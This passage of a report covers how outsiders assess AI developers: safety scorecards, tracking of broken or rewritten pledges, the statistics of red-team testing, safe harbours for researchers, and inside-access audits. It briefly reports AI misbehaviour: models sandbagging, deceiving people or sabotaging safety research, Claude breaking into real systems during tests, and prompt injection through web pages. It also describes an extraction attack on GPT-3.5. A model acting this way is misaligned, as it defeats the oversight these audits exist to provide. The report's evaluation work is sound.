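Under the second set of weights, Anthropic's total is 0.4 × 26 + 0.2 × (21 + 41 + 49) = 32.6, and OpenAI's is 0.4 × 32 + 0.2 × (28 + 38 + 35) = 33.0. OpenAI leads when risk identification gets more than about 36% of the weight and the other three parts share the rest equally. If governance gets the 40% instead, Anthropic leads by 37.2 to 33.6.

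Either choice is defensible. A company can't prepare for a risk it hasn't identified, but a list of risks is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop a launch. SaferAI's one-point gap between the two companies is therefore best treated as a tie. Scorers should choose their weights before they see the results, and publish the scores for each part so that readers can try other weights.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the next edition, which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

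### Kept, broken and rewritten promises

Scorecards mostly compare companies with a standard that somebody else chose, while commitment trackers compare a company with its own promises, so it can't object that it never agreed to the standard. *AI Safety Policies*, an early exercise from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was somewhere between the two. It scored companies' published policies against a list from the British government. Google DeepMind received 75%, losing marks partly because it was still preparing its policy on managing risks as models become more capable.

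Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies, twelve had done so and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not.

Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Wan and colleagues later scored 16 signatories on the public evidence that they had kept them. The evidence was thinnest on protecting model weights from theft, about which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024. Those 11 may still have kept the promise, since a company can have excellent security without disclosing it, but the public had no evidence that they had.

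Sometimes a company's own documents provide evidence of a breach. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) that xAI had violated its new safety policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, had spotted the violation.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments had built a lasting replacement. A company may have good reasons for a change, such as evidence that an old threshold measured the wrong thing.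 But companies often don't give their reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change improves a pledge or weakens it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. The next month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

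OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

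The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, also disputed OpenAI's account, saying the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that grades OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it should at least have told readers about this connection.

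Public documents can help settle what the framework required, but they cannot show how autonomous the model was. Assessing that depends largely on OpenAI's tests and its staff's judgement. OpenAI's admission that the framework is ambiguous helps its defence, because it is harder to prove that a company broke an unclear rule. The ambiguity also means that readers could not have known what OpenAI had promised. California's attorney general, who can seek penalties under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

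### Reasons to distrust a score

A company can disclose a bad practice and still receive full marks for disclosure. Stanford's scorers give a point for publishing risk thresholds, whether they are strict or lax. They may also give a point to a company that says it lacks some information but names the supplier that has it. SaferAI's criteria are more closely related to safety, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could earn marks for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are true. A company with strong safeguards, meanwhile, will score badly if its documents are sparse.

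Companies can also learn what the scorers want to read. In 2025 Stanford's team gave them a sample answer for each indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples. This made the answers easier to compare, and it doesn't necessarily mean that IBM's disclosures were empty. The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but Wan and colleagues report that these did not affect the scores. IBM's answers are published, so readers can assess them directly.

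A company's score also depends on whether it writes its own report. Reports that Stanford's team compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves, partly because a company can reveal new information while the team can use only what is already public. But who wrote the report probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Companies that wrote no report also did somewhat worse on six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as downloadable weights. They averaged 3.5 points out of 6, against 4.6 for the others.

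Scorers can disagree even on simple questions. The 138 disputed cases in Stanford's index amount to about 11 indicators per company, while Google and Amazon finished only two points apart. The scorers settle on a single answer through discussion, but a different pair might have reached another one. SaferAI's scale requires finer judgements, such as whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%).

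Changes between editions make trends in the scores hard to interpret. Only nine of Stanford's 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. The team also made some questions harder. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The selection of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports.

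For these reasons, the drop in the average from 58 to 40.69 does not show that transparency fell by nearly a third. Comparing the same companies is more informative, and seven of the nine that Stanford scored in both years did worse in 2025. The best evidence of a decline is that a company has stopped publishing a fact it used to disclose. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, which makes its recent results easier to compare.

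### Whether scores change what companies do

There is good evidence that scorecards can get companies to publish more. In 2024, when Stanford first asked developers to write their own reports for its index, the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each received. The developers wrote the reports in direct response to the index, so it is reasonable to credit the index for much of the new disclosure.

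Weight security is another example. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in Stanford's index described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. Similarly, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time and provided new information. These accounts all come from organisations with an interest in showing that their own scorecards work, though readers can check the disclosures themselves.

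The effect can also fade. Fourteen companies wrote reports for Stanford in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of Stanford's 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which scored highest, sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in a model. The index may have given these companies a convenient way to publish information their customers already wanted.

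The evidence that scores make companies behave more safely is much weaker. A developer that describes its security for the first time may not have improved it. Four of the largest developers weakened their pause pledges while the Future of Life Institute was grading them twice a year. Companies also expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so the law is at least as likely as any scorecard to have prompted the change.

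A better test would track one practice over several years, comparing companies that knew they were being scored on it with similar companies that were not scored. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in Stanford's 2025 index and received no score, so they could serve as a rough comparison group. But companies that refuse to be scored may differ in other ways from those that agree. Researchers would also need evidence of what each company did, as well as what it published.

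## Testing released models without the developer's help

Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot, but it takes care to produce a result that the developer can't easily dismiss.

### From a claim to a published result

A tester first needs a claim that an experiment could contradict, such as that a chatbot's free web version gives out a private person's phone number in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for one. "The chatbot respects privacy" is too vague. The claim also determines how many prompts the test needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Comparing two models takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one, at 0.5% instead of 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each.

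Next, the tester chooses a product and records its version. Developers offer the same model through a website, an API and other companies' software, each of which may add its own filters and instructions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted their users. Developers told the researchers that a repair team needs to know the model, version, access channel and location, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

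The prompts should resemble the requests that the claim covers. For the privacy claim, the tester could recruit volunteers whose details appear online and ask the chatbot about them in different wordings and languages. Some prompts should be harmless, such as a request for a shop's phone number, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Chatbot responses are generated partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful response the next. Testers should try each prompt several times and count both the harmful responses and the prompts that produced them. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive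 a harmful response.

The tester should write the grading rules before reading any answers. In the privacy test, for example, the tester has to decide whether an invented phone number counts as a failure. Two people should grade a sample separately to check whether the rules are clear. A second AI model can then grade the rest if its grades on the sample closely match theirs.

A provider may also change the model during the test without saying so. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how to detect this by comparing a service's answers with those of a reference copy. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to the correct model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) could detect 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost only cents. They also kept false alarms within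 their limit on all 26 honest services. Both methods need a copy of the model, so they suit open-weight models that other companies host. With a closed model, the tester can repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. This check is weaker because an update may affect only other kinds of request.

A tester who finds a flaw that an attacker could use should tell the developer before telling the public. The report should include the prompts, the responses and the number of attempts, because a single screenshot doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Some harmful output is illegal even to possess, so a tester who encounters it should not attach it to a report. Few of the reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey explain what to do instead.

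The published result should include the claim, the product version and dates, the grading rules, and the exact numbers of trials and failures. Outsiders can easily improve on the industry's usual reporting. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. The dates matter because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

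### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would have a 59% chance of showing no failures in a test of that size.

To find the 95% upper bound after a clean test, the tester looks for the failure rate that would have produced a clean result only 5% of the time:

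(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

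Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 29,956 by the exact formula. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 30,000 trials leaves rates of up to about 1 in 6,300 plausible. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, since ten million requests of the relevant kind each day would produce 1,000 failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 analysis by Littlewood and Strigini to show that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials.

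Trials are independent if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Test prompts are often not independent because people write them in families from a common template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number in each family and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 30,000 prompts count as only about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

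Real use violates the assumption more severely. An attacker changes each request in response to the last answer, then shares whatever works, so a rare failure can become common within days. The bound also applies only to the kinds of request in the test. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

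Skilled attackers can often learn more about a model than they would from a larger set of fixed prompts. But if they fail to break it, readers need to know how often the same method succeeds when a fault is present. Kaur recommends trying the method on a model that is known to have the fault. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with an unsafe one (10%). If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model, which is very weak evidence of safety. A hundred messages in which the attacker builds on earlier answers count as one trial.

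### Terms of service, account bans and the law

Companies' terms of service prohibit much of this work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. The suspensions cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney made it hard to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Most of the other cases are anonymous and come from Longpre and colleagues' own circle, so they do not show how common bans are. They also leave out people who were too worried to start such research.

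American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits, and in some cases prosecution, over unauthorised access to a computer. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

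Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, and NTIA, a federal agency that advises on such requests, supported the request. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024, saying the research was outside the scope of Section 1201 (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). The head of the office attributed the researchers' problems to companies' control of their own platforms (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

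The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the office's refusal to grant an exemption as a partial win because the office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped developers from banning researchers' accounts. Researchers who test open-weight models can avoid bans by running the models on their own machines.

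The cost of testing a model depends mostly on the task. If a short question costs two cents to ask and grade, 30,000 trials cost $600. If each trial has an AI agent complete a task that costs five dollars to run, the same number of trials costs $150,000. Some developers give researchers free credits, but then the developer chooses who can afford to test its models.

### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

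In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would commit a company not to sue good-faith testers, to treat their work as authorised access, and to waive any terms of service that prohibit it. Testers would have to respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic gave themselves in their policies at the time. The promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't prevent a prosecution.

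The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect testers' accounts. The company would try not to penalise legitimate research. It would also offer an appeal with clear reasons and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because it depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Protecting accounts is harder because the company has to decide whether to block someone while the suspicious activity is happening. Advance approval helps, but it could exclude independent testers like the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

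In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for coordinated disclosure. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report with rules of conduct for testers, the two safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would track repairs and share reports among developers. Sharing would be useful because an attack on one model often works on others, so telling only one company can leave its competitors' users exposed.

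Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research that any company using its platform can adopt (SiliconANGLE (2026)). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists the 2025 proposal among the recommendations it follows, and says that companies should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. Adopting the safe harbour does not oblige a company to open more of its systems to testing.

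HackerOne's guide doesn't name any frontier developer that has adopted the AI safe harbour. Participating companies display a badge, which testers can look for before starting. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. Anthropic's policy defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, so a study of political bias, for example, may not qualify. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

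Legislators have done less. The Copyright Office suggested that they or another agency might be better placed to address the issue, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. They wanted the safe harbours to cover only testers who follow established good practice, to avoid excusing careless work.

There is now a working tool for shared reporting, also called FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their tool turns one form into a report that all of them can use, but at its launch in July it could deliver reports to only a few. It is meant to connect the existing reporting channels, which differ widely. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the forms ranged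 from 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Google's programme covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defined and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

### Whether testing changes products

The best-measured example is Gender Shades, an audit of how accurately face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii identified the gender of people in photographs. It found the highest error rates for women with darker skin, and it named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply.

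| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and that of Kairos, a smaller company, was 22.5%. This suggests that naming the other three companies helped lower their error rates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear how much either had improved since then. Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

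Evidence about general-purpose models is less systematic. In late 2023, outside researchers found that a simple repetitive request could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produce fragments of personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before they published, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025). This is good evidence that a private report can lead to a fix, but it doesn't include error rates from before and after the fix.

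More recent fixes are hard to trace to outside tests. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive. Testers can provide some of the missing evidence by repeating a test after the next update. They should include new prompts, in case the developer fixed only the examples it was sent.

### What black-box tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that even careful outside tests have serious blind spots. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also can't study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, they can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a filter has blocked its answer.

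A good result can also be misleading. A hiring system might pass a statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning that affects other applicants. A developer that knows the test prompts can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Experiments that give testers different levels of access to the same model can measure how much these problems matter.

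*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that a failure in a black-box test is definitely a failure of the system, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive about what the system will do. Testers can also use the same test on products that work in different ways, and reuse it after a developer changes its training methods. But the paper accepts that these tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so black-box access is not always enough for an audit.

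The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Someone checking whether a chatbot will reveal their phone number has little reason to care whether the model or a filter prevents it, but the difference matters a great deal to someone assessing what could happen if an attacker got past the filter. A test also covers only what some users experience, since the product may behave differently in another country, in a long conversation or after an update.

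*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If regulators presume a product is safe, outsiders have to find the failures, but if they presume it is unsafe, the developer has to show that failures are rare enough. That could mean paying for 30,000 trials without a failure. For the rarest catastrophic failures, Kaur argues that no practical number of fixed prompts would be enough, and that developers should say so and present other kinds of evidence.

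## Carrying out an audit with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, sets out the fullest published design for an audit with inside access. Many of its 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they know the practical problems first-hand but also have an interest in the outcome. The design is for developers that keep their weights private, since much of it concerns how to show confidential material to outsiders safely.

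Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that no audit had yet met their full definition. METR has since tried several of the steps at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how they work in practice.

### Deciding what to examine

The auditor and the company first agree on a contract that sets the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour the developer did not intend, such as an AI agent deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broader social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

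For each risk, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both checks need something definite to compare the evidence with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science on whether people could lose control of AI is not yet advanced enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make precise, standardised claims on the subject, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on tests of its behaviour only because training taught it to do well on those tests. An auditor can still establish narrower facts, such as whether the company ran a test as it described. The auditor may also have to get the company to write down a claim that evidence could contradict.

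Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit with a narrow scope can be accurate about part of a company but misleading about the company as a whole.

An auditor may look at the best-behaved model and miss a more dangerous one. The paper calls this "portfolio blindness". Developers run many models at once, including research versions, customised copies for large customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An internal coding agent may run without the safeguards that a public chatbot has. In mid-July, for example, an audit of Anthropic's public products alone would have missed Model 2.

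The product around the model can also change, which the paper calls "configuration drift". Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can't browse the web, and a month later the company gives it a browser. The weights are the same, but a hostile web page can now feed the chatbot instructions. The same problem arises if the auditor tests a setup that never matched the real one. Developers make this mistake too, as when the Claude cybersecurity tests accidentally ran with an internet connection.

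An auditor who tests a model on its own could underestimate or overestimate the danger, because the risk also depends on how the model is used and controlled. A model might refuse to write a complete piece of malware but help with each component in a separate chat, and an AI agent that carries out many steps in a row could then put the components together. Conversely, a company can keep the risk from a model with worrying tendencies low by tightly controlling what the model can do.

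Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its secrets badly. Its API might have strict identity checks and good monitoring for abuse, while its weights sit on a poorly defended server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the API's protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

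To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records can reveal models the auditor would otherwise not know about, since a large amount of unexplained computing could mean an undisclosed training run. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly found regular assessments of a company more promising than reviews of single models at release. But auditing the whole company takes more specialists and requires the company to open far more of its records.

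### Access, documents and interviews

At a minimum, the auditor must be able to send the model many requests without hitting the usual limits. To estimate the worst case, the auditor also needs versions of the model without safeguards, because an attacker may find a way past them. Some questions require grey-box or white-box access.

The company should agree not to read the auditor's test questions or train on them. Otherwise its next model could pass by memorising the answers. Auditors can hide distinctive strings of text in their tests. If a later model reproduces one, they know the company trained on the tests.

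Companies worry that an auditor will leak their secrets or carry them to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads the most sensitive files and stays out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also work in the company's offices or on laptops that it monitors. A newer approach is to run the auditor's tests inside protected hardware, so that the company can't see the tests and the auditor can't copy the model. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

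The contract should also state what the auditor may publish. These terms vary widely, even for the same auditor and company. For METR's October 2026 review, Anthropic could have blocked publication. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The November terms are much better for readers, because a company with a veto could hide the existence of an unfavourable review. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

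The auditor then reads the company's records, including risk assessments, release checklists, incident reports, notes of decisions, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Comparing private documents with public ones can show whether the public account left out anything important. For its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

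Preparing records for an outsider can expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

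This is good evidence that an outsider's request can improve a company's own work. It also shows that an auditor can go wrong by assuming a company's file is complete. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have hidden the missing transcripts, but an auditor who received only the original set would have counted three incidents.

Interviews help the auditor find out whether people follow the written procedures. The auditor might ask the safety, security, policy and product teams separately who could have stopped the last release, then compare their answers with the official policy. Knowing who wrote a document and what pressures they were under also helps. Staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer, so Brundage and colleagues want them to have a protected way to contact the auditor and, at the highest levels of assurance, suggest rewards for reporting deception.

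### Re-running the company's tests

A company may report dozens of its own evaluations, and an auditor rarely has time to repeat them all. Brundage and colleagues recommend repeating a sample to verify that the company ran them as it described. A larger sample provides stronger evidence.

Suppose a company reports 50 evaluations and has misreported five of them. The auditor chooses ten at random to re-run. The auditor misses the problem only if all five misreported evaluations are among the 40 left out. The first has a 40 in 50 chance of being left out. If it is, the second has a 39 in 49 chance, and so on:

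(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31

The auditor therefore has about a 31% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though a tenth of the results are false.

| Evaluations re-run, out of 50 | Chance of missing all five misreported ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 22 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.7% |

To reduce the chance to 5%, the auditor has to re-run 22 evaluations, nearly half the total. A single misreported evaluation, perhaps the one that would have delayed a launch, is much harder to catch. A random sample of ten misses it 80% of the time.

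These figures assume that the auditor recognises a false result when re-running the test. But models' answers vary between runs, so the reported and re-run results may differ by chance. If each re-run of a misreported evaluation has only an 80% chance of exposing it, the chance of missing all five with a sample of ten rises from 31% to 41%.

An auditor can do better by focusing on the results that the company had most reason to misreport. Suppose 20 of the 50 evaluations affected whether the company could release the model, and all five false results are among them. Ten re-runs chosen from those 20 would miss all five less than 2% of the time. But if the false results are all among the other 30, this sample will miss them all. Choosing seven from the first group and three from the second is a compromise, with an 8% chance of missing all five if they are in the first group and a 57% chance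 if they are in the second. Whatever the method, the auditor should choose the sample only after the company has reported its results, so the company can't take extra care with the ones it expects the auditor to check.

Re-running a test also can't show whether it was a good test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures as well, and to write down in advance what would count as a pass or a failure. Auditors should also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and look for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

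### Corrections, conclusions and expiry

Before the auditor finishes, the company should get a chance to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, because an outsider can easily misread a technical document. The company could also use this chance to press for a kinder conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the company to comment only at fixed points and the auditor to record each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. If the company and auditor still disagree, an arbitrator could decide.

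While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic both changed their documents before publication. Anthropic's staff had also checked the report themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an internal review by two colleagues alongside METR's. Brundage and colleagues think an internal review depends too much on the company to provide credible assurance by itself, though it can remove simple errors before outside reviewers begin.

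The final report should state what the auditor did and did not examine, the reasoning behind the conclusion, and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. It should also list any reservations and recommend fixes. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion.

The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company write the summary, provided the auditor confirms in writing that it is fair. This protects confidential details, but a fair summary can still be too vague to be useful. Readers need at least the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and a statement of whether the omitted material matters.

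An audit's conclusion holds only while the facts behind it stay the same. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list those facts, such as the model's version and safeguards, and to lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when one changes. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the product for changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

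METR's recent work shows why dates matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report* gives the period it covered, 16 February to 16 March 2026. The November review of Anthropic concerned the models the company had on 15 July, almost four months before the public read the conclusion. A finding that old can help readers judge whether the company's reasoning was sound, but it is weak evidence about the models the company uses now.

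### Four levels of assurance

A higher AI Assurance Level (AAL) means readers can rely more on the audit, not that the company is safer. An auditor could conclude with very high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table's readiness estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
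| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Re-running a sample of company tests; extensive attacks; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models; training data; authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
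| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and full access for several independently chosen teams | Checks on hardware; surprise inspections; attempts to defeat the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

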